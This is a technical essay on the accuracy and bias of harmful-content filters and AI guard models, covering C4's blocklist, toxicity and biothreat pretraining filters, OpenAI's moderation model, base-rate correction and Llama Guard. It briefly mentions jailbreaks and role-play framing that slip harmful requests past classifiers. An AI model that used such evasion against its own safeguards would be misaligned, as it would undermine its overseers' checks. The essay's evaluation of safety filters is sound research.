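- A URL list removes every page from the sites on it, whatever a page contains. The clinic's page passes unless someone has listed its site by mistake.
- A word blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. The page contains "sex", which is on the best-known list, so it goes.
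- A toxicity classifier scores the page or each of its sentences. If it learned from online comments, "gay" may push the scores up, but at a high threshold the page probably passes.
- A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles reference text such as Wikipedia. Chatty advice to teenagers may score too low, while a well-written racist essay may pass.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted their methods of reducing harmful text into eight types. For example, some developers took text only from trusted sources, and some cited a safety policy without describing the filter. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mentioned no method. Newer reports tend to disclose less than those from a few years earlier. Most of the evidence about these filters therefore comes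 from corpora that anyone can download.

### What C4's blocklist removed

Google researchers used the most studied of these filters to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Their blocklist began as a list of words that a search engine should not suggest as autocompletions. They removed every document that contained even one listed word.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured what the blocklist removed by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every other filter. The blocklist cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million (8%) and the number of tokens (roughly, words) from 198 billion to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed.

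Long documents are at greater risk because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If a harmless text uses such a word once in every 20,000 words on average, and the uses are independent, the chance of removing a text of n words is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ

The formula gives a false-positive rate of 2% for a text of 400 words and 22% for one of 5,000. It is a rough guide because listed words cluster by topic in real text, but a blocklist's false-positive rate does differ between a short notice and a long medical article.

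Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% were still removed correctly, since the list also contains slurs and a document about politics can be hateful.

The closest thing to an error rate for the blocklist comes from a small manual check of documents it removed. The share that was neither offensive nor sexual was 22% among 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% among 50 that mentioned "gay". The blocklist's precision was therefore about 78% on the first sample and 64% on the second, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points because the samples were small. The blocklist was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race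 or ethnicity.

The blocklist's removal rates differed most between dialects. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled African American English, 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Other filters remove different text than C4's blocklist does. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They found the names of people in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. In it, "post-colonial" covers people born in formerly colonised countries and members of minorities such as African Americans.

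| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
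| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed text about women more often than text about men of the same origin. The ratio between the two removal rates was largest for profanity-check and for the FastText classifier, a small, fast model trained on Jigsaw's comments, but both removed less than 1% of the text about any group. C4's word list removed a smaller share of text in this study than in C4, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences instead of whole documents.

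The two quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and they removed far more text than the toxicity filters did. One of them used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, as its reference text. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, they would account for 21.2% after C4's word list and 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. A corpus that has passed through both types of filter could therefore have a higher share of mentions of women than the raw web, even though every toxicity filter removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men.

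None of these percentages is an error rate, because nobody labelled the passages as harmful or harmless. With base rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F, a filter removes

πR + (1 − π)F

of the text. The FastText classifier removed 0.3% of the mentions of Western men and 0.9% of those of Western women. Suppose that its recall was 60% and its false-positive rate for men 0.1%, which implies that about 0.33% of the passages about men were harmful. Two explanations would then fit the figure for women equally well:

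1. The classifier was equally accurate for both, but 1.3% of the passages about women were harmful, four times the share for men.
2. The passages were equally often harmful, but the false-positive rate for women was 0.7%, seven times the rate for men.

The first explanation has some support, since much of the removed text about Western women may have been explicit. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. Both explanations imply the same effect on the corpus, but only the second would make the classifier unfair in the sense of having unequal error rates.

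The classifiers also flagged mostly different sentences. FastText flagged 2,649 and profanity-check 2,155, but only about 950 were on both lists. For the roughly 2,900 sentences that only one flagged, one of the two must be wrong, unless they detect different kinds of harm, which Stranisci and Hardmeier think likely. Quality classifiers can't replace either one, since the Wikipedia filter kept about 90% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

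In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 491 web pages. On these pages, Perspective had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. Perspective was trained on comments about rudeness and abuse, while the experts also counted health disinformation and guides to fraud as toxic.

Precision would be lower than 80% on a full crawl because about a third of the test pages were toxic, while the researchers estimate that 2% to 4% of pages in web corpora are. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6.6%, which would give a precision of about 19% if 3% of pages were toxic. Precision might be somewhat higher in practice because the test includes many deliberately difficult benign pages, such as articles about extremism or suicide prevention.

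Even GPT-4o, a much stronger system, had difficulty with news reports. Mendu and colleagues gave it a detailed prompt, and it reached 87% precision and 79% recall on toxic pages overall. Its recall was 87% for sexual content but 61% for hate and violence, where it had trouble separating pages that promote hate from pages that report it. The researchers then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier small enough to filter whole corpora, and most of HarmFormer's false positives were again news reports. HarmFormer's published F1 of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so mistakes it shares with GPT-4o count as correct.

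### Two ways to measure dialect

The evidence on dialect seems to conflict. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, an exception among recent projects because its makers checked their toxicity filter for effects on English dialects. Soldaini and colleagues (2024), who built Dolma, compared Reddit forums devoted to particular places and found that the share of text the filter flagged differed by less than five percentage points.

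In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts in African American Language, also called African American English. The texts came from RedPajama-v2, a collection of 20.8 billion web documents with precomputed scores that developers can use to choose their own filters. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave these texts lower average scores than texts in White Mainstream English, and so were more likely to remove them. The study compared average scores, not decisions at a threshold, so it does not show how many more texts in African American Language a developer would lose.

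Both tests use a stand-in for dialect, since web pages seldom reveal the writer's dialect. Dolma uses the place a forum is about. But people in any city write in many ways, and most comments in most forums are probably close to standard English. Suppose that 5% of the comments in one forum and 1% in another are in African American English, and that a filter removes 42% of such comments and 6.2% of the rest, as C4's blocklist did with documents. The filter would remove 8.0% of the first forum's comments and 6.6% of the second's. A nearly sevenfold difference between dialects would appear as a difference of only 1.4 percentage points between forums. Dolma's result is therefore weak evidence about dialects, although it is good evidence about regions.

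*Data Caricatures* uses the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on who lives there, and it estimates the probability that a text is written in each demographic group's English. These probabilities are very poorly calibrated on web pages. Three native speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. The texts with the highest probabilities were the least likely to show the dialect, and many of them were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

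The test of the 16 filters used texts with an estimated probability of at least 0.8 of being in African American Language. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of those texts were not in African American Language, and some of the low-scoring ones were lists of search terms that a quality filter should remove. The 42% figure for C4 is uncertain for the same reason. Experiments on tweets and comments also found the bias, so there is little doubt that it exists, but its size on web pages is uncertain.

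In a second experiment, *Data Caricatures* relied less on the dialect classifier by including hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of African American speakers in conversation. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over both lyrics and tweets. This shows that filters respond to the type of text, but without matching transcripts of white speakers, it doesn't show whether they treat the everyday speech of African American and white speakers equally.

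The blocklist doesn't explain most of the scarcity of African American Language in C4. Documents that the classifier assigned to this dialect made up 0.07% of C4 and only 0.11% of the version without the blocklist.

### From a filtered corpus to a weaker classifier

Nearly all current safety classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so a filter's errors could return as errors in a later classifier. In the best experiment on this, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models on C4 after removing documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57% and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, so nearly all the documents discarded by the strictest filter were ones that Perspective did not rate as probably toxic.

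Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering harmed the model using the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1, and by 0.90 on those with scores of 0.5 or more. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell by a factor of 1.2 on the first set and 2.5 on the second.

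Filtering raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African American English (5.53 compared with 4.77). It also raised the loss more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase.

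The filtered models produced less toxic text, according to both Perspective scores and human ratings, but the scores matched the ratings less closely as filtering became stricter. For models trained on strongly filtered text, sometimes combined with other methods, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

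Some of this disagreement comes from the base rate. If filtering cuts the toxic share of a model's outputs from 5% to 0.5%, the precision of a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate falls from 83% to 31%. A developer who keeps filtering until the automatic score reaches zero will eventually be removing mostly false positives.

Perspective scores and human ratings also gave different results for dialect. When the researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, Perspective rated at least one of 25 replies as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters scored 100 replies per dialect, and the average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

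Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity by training a simple classifier on each language model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the strictly filtered one. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) reports the same trade-off, so a developer may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity well and one that generates less of it. A model trained on few insults has few examples from which to learn how insults differ from jokes or quotations.

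A filter could therefore harm minority groups twice, by removing their text and by weakening the later classifiers that judge it. Researchers have measured most of the steps, though with different filters and imperfect stand-ins for dialect:

1. Filters remove more of the text that a classifier assigns to African American English. Dodge and colleagues measured this for a blocklist.
2. A model trained on filtered text predicts that dialect less well. Welbl and colleagues measured this for a filter that used Perspective.
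3. A classifier built on the filtered model recognises toxicity less well. Welbl and colleagues measured this as a single F1 for all texts.
4. The classifier's extra errors fall mainly on the groups whose text the filter removed. This is an inference, since one overall F1 cannot show who bears the errors.

The inference is plausible, but the effect could be weaker in modern guard models than in Welbl's simple classifier. Developers fine-tune the whole guard model on many labelled examples of harm, which can teach it some of what the filter removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that fine-tuning reduces the effects of pretraining choices but does not eliminate them.

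### Filters for dangerous technical knowledge

Recent filters often target knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so an ordinary scientific paper may count as harmful. Developers have published more about these filters' errors, and the details show how much an error rate depends on the test set.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text related to biological threats in two stages. Documents with at least two of the 6,178 terms on a blocklist, such as "filoviruses" or "phage library", went on to a trained classifier. On 30,330 labelled test documents, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, which works out to a false-positive rate of 69%.

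The same blocklist flagged 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the researchers' pretraining corpus, so its false-positive rate there can't have been higher than 8.4%. The test was much harder because its benign documents included thousands of general biology papers. They also included 6,637 web pages that the researchers had drawn only from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it was certain to misclassify all of them.

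The same choice makes the 98% recall less reassuring. A dangerous web page without two listed terms could never enter the test, so the test can't measure how many such pages the blocklist missed. The figure mainly measures recall on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the listed terms came from papers in the same collection.

For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues settled on a classifier threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.4%, and a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.0%. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.0105 would be right for someone who considered a miss 94 times as bad as a false flag.

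The researchers acknowledge that false positives were probably common. The documents that both stages removed included a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmers' discussion about hiding source code. Most removals from the question-and-answer site StackExchange looked like mistakes. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may be why it also flagged translation exercises.

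These mistakes did little harm to the language model's general performance. When the blocklist alone was used throughout training, average accuracy on tests of biothreat-related knowledge fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, while the average on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, many contain the same information, so a pretraining filter can tolerate false positives that would be unacceptable in a chat service. However, the general tests would not show whether the model had become worse at a task such as answering questions about public health.

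At Anthropic, a filter's test-set score was a poor guide to its usefulness, even when the score was high. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers to harmless and harmful science questions. On these answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy in its prompt had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94.

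The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check after the small one. Language models trained on the resulting text showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. The small classifier worked better alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it cut the trained models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%), without a significant loss on other tests.

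Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their token classifier had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for their document classifier, but the token filter was better at preventing the model from learning medicine for the same loss of biology knowledge. The two F1 scores measure different things, since removing a correctly classified document can still discard hundreds of harmless sentences along with a few medical ones.

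Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the token labels at random to measure how much classifier errors matter. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, while further increases did less damage. Lowering the threshold could compensate for a weak classifier. This also removed more harmless text, but large enough models could learn the harmless subjects from what remained.

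Rathi and Radford's filtered models were trained on very little medical text, but a simple classifier built on a filtered model still separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one built on an unfiltered model. The gap shrank as the models grew. This seems to contradict the findings on toxicity. They explain that medical text is full of words that were rare in a filtered model's training data, so the classifier only has to separate rare words from common ones. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in a hostile combination. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one at the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease.

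## OpenAI's moderation model: labelling a sample in which harm is over-represented

A moderation service has to judge whatever its customers send, whereas a pretraining filter runs over a fixed collection of web pages. OpenAI has offered a moderation service, the Moderation API, since 2022. Developers send it a text and receive a score for each of several kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the first model. OpenAI trained it on a sample that deliberately over-represented harmful text compared with customer traffic.

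### Finding rare harms to label

Among prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hate with threats. To collect 1,000 examples of threatening hate from random traffic, annotators would have to read almost six million prompts. Markov and colleagues used active learning instead, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. Each round had four steps:

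1. Draw a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest model.
2. Select some texts at random, some that score above a threshold in a category, and some that score closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Combine the selections and reweight them so that the commonest kinds of text do not crowd out the others.
4. Label the selected texts, add them to the training set and retrain the model.

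To measure the gain from active learning, the researchers ran the procedure twice, starting each time from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the latest model scored 500,000 texts, and the researchers sent about 2,000 of them to annotators. They chose those texts by active learning in one run and at random in the other.

| Category | Share of random texts | Share of actively chosen texts | Ratio |
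|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Any of these | 3.4% | 40.5% | 12 |

At these rates, the 6,000 texts from three rounds would include about 40 examples of threatening hate with active learning and two without it.

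Active learning also produced the better classifier in every category. Markov and colleagues measured this with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. The researchers report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories, but that figure may be unreliable. The validation set held about 5,500 texts from the traffic. If the researchers drew them at random, only about five involved self-harm and two contained threatening hate.

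With active learning, the model may also keep missing a kind of harm that it has never detected. Harmful texts that it scores near zero can enter the training set only through the random selection, which will rarely contain any.

### Synthetic text and public datasets

Markov and colleagues could find hardly any public data on self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. They varied the texts by combining random details in the prompts, such as a teenage narrator, an online forum and the word "camera". Later they gave GPT-3 real harmful examples to imitate and had annotators label the results. The classifier got worse when they added twice as many synthetic texts as they had real ones without having anyone check the labels.

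Markov and colleagues also used synthetic text to reduce the identity-term errors familiar from comment classifiers. An early version of their model confidently classified the words "black women." as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot either with a social group, which made a hateful sentence, or with an object such as "black blanket", which made a safe one. They wanted to teach the model that only the combination of an insult and a group is hateful. But every example that names a group is hateful, so these examples alone cannot teach the model that a neutral mention is harmless. They acknowledge that the finished model may still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay".

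Texts in public datasets are mostly short and come from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while OpenAI's traffic consisted of much longer prompts. The model learned to associate the "#" symbol with hate, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

The researchers tried to prevent such shortcuts with domain-adversarial training. The classifier first turns each text into a list of numbers, its representation. A second component, the critic, reads the representation and tries to give public texts a different average output from production texts. Training solves

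min { L_c + λ × max |average critic output on public texts − average critic output on production texts| }

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss and λ is 0.01. The critic adjusts its own weights to widen the gap, and the rest of the network adjusts to narrow it. The network is thus pushed towards features that look alike in both sources. The critic needs to know only where a text came from, so the 100,000 production texts used for this step needed no labels.

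The table gives AUPRC on production traffic for three training sets, without and with the critic. The first set had 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled production texts to the second.

| Category | Public | Public, critic | Plus synthetic | Plus synthetic, critic | Plus production | Plus production, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
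| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

Labelled production texts helped most. Without the critic, adding them raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. The critic was a useful substitute when the team had no labelled production texts, but it slightly hurt performance on the hate category once the team had them. The synthetic texts improved detection of hate but worsened detection of graphic violence.

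### Correcting scores for a changed base rate

Training on a sample with extra harmful texts tends to push scores up. If the sample differs from the traffic only in its base rate, the same odds calculation as for Perspective's scores can correct them. It follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the odds of harm for a text x and base rate π as

P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × π/(1 − π)

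The fraction in square brackets compares how common such a text is among harmful texts with how common it is among benign ones. Suppose that this fraction is the same in training, where the base rate is π_t, and in deployment, where it is π_d. Dividing one equation by the other removes the fraction and leaves

corrected odds = original odds × [π_d/(1 − π_d)] / [π_t/(1 − π_t)]

A model trained on a sample in which half the texts are harmful might give a score of 0.9 to a text from traffic in which 1% of texts are harmful.

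1. The original odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9.
2. The training odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the deployment odds are 0.01/0.99 = 1/99.
3. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 0.091.
4. The corrected probability is 0.091/1.091 = 0.083.

Only about one in twelve texts with that score is harmful. The correction subtracts the same amount, ln 99 = 4.6, from every logit, so an operator could instead leave the scores unchanged and raise the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0.99 on the original score.

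Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the formula in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, along with a method for estimating the new base rate when it is unknown. The method starts from the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data, with a classifier trained at a base rate of 50%, the method estimated a true base rate of 10% as 14.7%. An error of that size could matter a lot when the true rate is 0.1%. The correction also assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training distribution, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

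In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the research dataset Civil Comments after discarding benign comments until two remained for each toxic one. They left the test set at its original 8% toxic. The classifier's recall was 80.9% and its false-positive rate 8.0%. Those rates imply a precision of 83% at the training mix, but correcting for the test set's lower share of toxic comments reduces it to 47%.

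Training odds of 1/2 and test odds of 7,777/89,543 give a correction factor of 0.174. If discarding comments changed only the base rate, the same factor should also convert each identity group's toxic share in the training set into its share in the test set, which can be checked against the published counts.

| Comments mentioning | Toxic in training set | Corrected | Toxic in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
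| Men | 51% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| Women | 48% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| White people | 71% | 29.4% | 30.0% |
| Black people | 72% | 31.4% | 32.3% |
| Transgender people | 64% | 24.0% | 20.2% |
| Asian people | 44% | 12.0% | 9.7% |

The corrected shares are within one percentage point of the real ones for the four larger groups. The figures for the other two groups are based on only 26 and 21 toxic test comments. Undersampling can also worsen identity-term errors. A mention of Black people would by itself justify a score of 0.72 before the correction and 0.31 after it.

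### When the correction fails

The correction works if the mix of harmful texts is the same in training and deployment, and so is the mix of benign texts. New topics can change either mix. Suppose the text with the score of 0.9 got that score because it mentioned overdoses, as did 18% of harmful training texts and 2% of benign ones. The ratio of these rates is 9, as before. Now a nursing school adopts the classifier, and 20% of its students' benign questions mention overdoses. If the rate among harmful texts is still 18%, the ratio falls to 0.9, and at a base rate of 1% the true probability of harm is 0.9%. The corrected score is still 8.3%, about nine times too high.

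New users can cause the opposite error. If people start to present harmful requests as role-play, those requests will no longer contain the words that marked them as harmful in training. The classifier will then score them too low, and adjusting for the base rate can't correct this.

Active learning also breaks the condition. Saerens and colleagues assume that the training examples were picked only by their labels, but active learning picks texts by their scores, before anyone has labelled them. Selecting by score produces covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the probability of harm for any given text does not. *Shift Happens*, a 2021 paper on adjusting classifiers, distinguishes this from a change in class shares.

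Suppose that 5% of texts in the traffic concern violence and half of those are harmful, while 1% of all other texts are harmful. The base rate of harm is then 3.45%. If active learning draws 80% of its sample from the texts about violence, 40.2% of the sample is harmful. Both rates are close to those that Markov and colleagues measured. A classifier trained on this sample learns a probability of harm of 50% for texts about violence and 1% for the rest, which is also correct for the live traffic. The base-rate correction would wrongly cut the 50% to 5%.

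OpenAI's training set mixed actively chosen texts with random, public and synthetic ones, so it would be wrong either to apply the full correction or to skip it. Real classifiers also only approximate the true probabilities, and *Shift Happens* notes that such classifiers can perform worse under covariate shift. The dependable way to calibrate the scores is to label a fresh random sample of traffic and compare the scores with the labels. For the rarest categories, that again means reading an enormous number of harmless texts.

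### From comments to conversations with chatbots

Chatbots introduced a different kind of text, because their users ask questions and give instructions, while people who comment online mostly state opinions. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023, and judged 7.1% of them toxic. The toxic messages included jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Over 99% of all the messages were in English.

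The researchers tested two moderation services and also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on different datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
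| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The RoBERTa rows are the better evidence that comments are poor training data for chats, because only the training data changed between them. The two services were also tested against a definition of toxicity that was not their own, and their thresholds may have been too high for these messages. In a trial on 720 messages, the share of toxic messages generally rose with both services' scores, although no threshold cleanly separated toxic messages from benign ones. The services could therefore rank chats better than their recall suggests.

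Newer models do much better on the same messages. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores of 76% to 81% for six language models that reason about a written policy before they judge a text. The comparison with 2023 favours the newer models because OpenAI wrote a policy prompt for this test and the dataset had been public for two years. Even at an F1 of 81%, a model with equal precision and recall would miss 19% of toxic messages.

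OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its open reasoning model for judging texts against a written policy. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so for biology and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company first runs small classifiers with high recall, like those in the Moderation API, and sends the content they flag to a reasoning model.

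### The current model

The Moderation API still uses a GPT-4o-based model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It covers 13 categories, including advice on committing crimes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same training approach as in 2022, with active learning, expert annotation and synthetic text. AUPRC on public data ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The score for harassment has risen from 0.619 in 2022 to 0.832, while the score for hate has stayed at about 0.79. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has since changed its categories. The outside audit of five commercial services tested OpenAI's service before this model came out.

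OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) states that the scores "now more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation and will be more consistent across future models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum adds that thresholds should therefore carry over to later models with little change. But OpenAI's current guide warns that rules relying on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes, and advises against treating scores as automatic blocking decisions.

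Neither the announcement nor the 2026 document gives an ECE, a reliability diagram or the base rate of the texts OpenAI used for calibration. Without that base rate, a customer cannot apply the correction. If OpenAI calibrated a category on traffic with 1% harm, and a customer's traffic has 0.1%, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 9% for that customer, assuming that harmful texts look the same in both sets of traffic and so do harmless ones. A customer with unusual topics or users would have to label a sample of its own.

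In 2022, only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's moderation model were not in English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it in other languages. OpenAI reports that the 2024 model improved on its predecessor by 42% in an internal test of 40 languages, and did better in 98% of them. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

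These ratios show how weak the earlier model was. OpenAI used a weighted AUPRC for this test, which cannot exceed 1. If the ratios refer to it, the earlier model scored at most 1/6.4 = 0.16 in Telugu, 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. In ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian, the new model did better than the old one had in English. But AUPRC measures ranking, so these figures don't show how often the service would flag a harmless Telugu message at a given threshold, or whether a score of 0.8 means the same in Telugu as in English.

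## An audit of nine guard models' confidence

OpenAI publishes no calibration figures for its moderation service, but anyone can measure the calibration of a guard model whose weights are free to download. Liu and colleagues tested nine such models and found that all were poorly calibrated on average, most because they were too confident. They also tried three ways of correcting the scores. Contextual calibration, one of the three, looks better in the published averages than it should because two of the test sets contain only harmful prompts.

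### How a language model becomes a guard

A guard model starts as an ordinary language model, which its developers fine-tune to write a verdict on a conversation. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built the first version of Meta's guard:

1. They took users' opening messages from a dataset on harmlessness that Anthropic had published.
2. They had an internal version of Meta's language model Llama write replies, some cooperative and some refusing.
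3. Meta's red team, whose job is to provoke unsafe behaviour from models, labelled 13,997 pairs of message and reply. Each message and each reply got its own label, safe or unsafe, and a harm category.
4. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of the pairs.

The guard's input contains a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, the required output format, and an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the violated categories after "unsafe". An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the list. To teach the guard to follow the list, the researchers removed the violated categories from some training examples and changed those examples' labels to "safe".

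As in other guard models, the score comes from the logits of the two label words, just before the guard writes its first word. If d is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", then

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Llama Guard's training data differed from live traffic. About 48% of the messages and 53% of the replies were unsafe. Only 89 messages concerned suicide or self-harm. One model wrote all the replies.

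WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a larger and more varied training set. It contained 86,759 examples, with responses from eight models and some extra ones from GPT-4 (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). Most of the prompts that had responses came with both a refusal and a compliant answer. The set also included benign prompts that look dangerous, similar to asking how to kill a Python process.

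### Nine guards on ordinary test sets

Besides WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard, Liu and colleagues tested two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, one "defensive" and one "permissive", and MD-Judge from the Shanghai AI Lab. The other two were HarmBench classifiers, which researchers at the University of Illinois and the Center for AI Safety built on Llama 2 and Mistral. MD-Judge and the HarmBench classifiers classify only responses.

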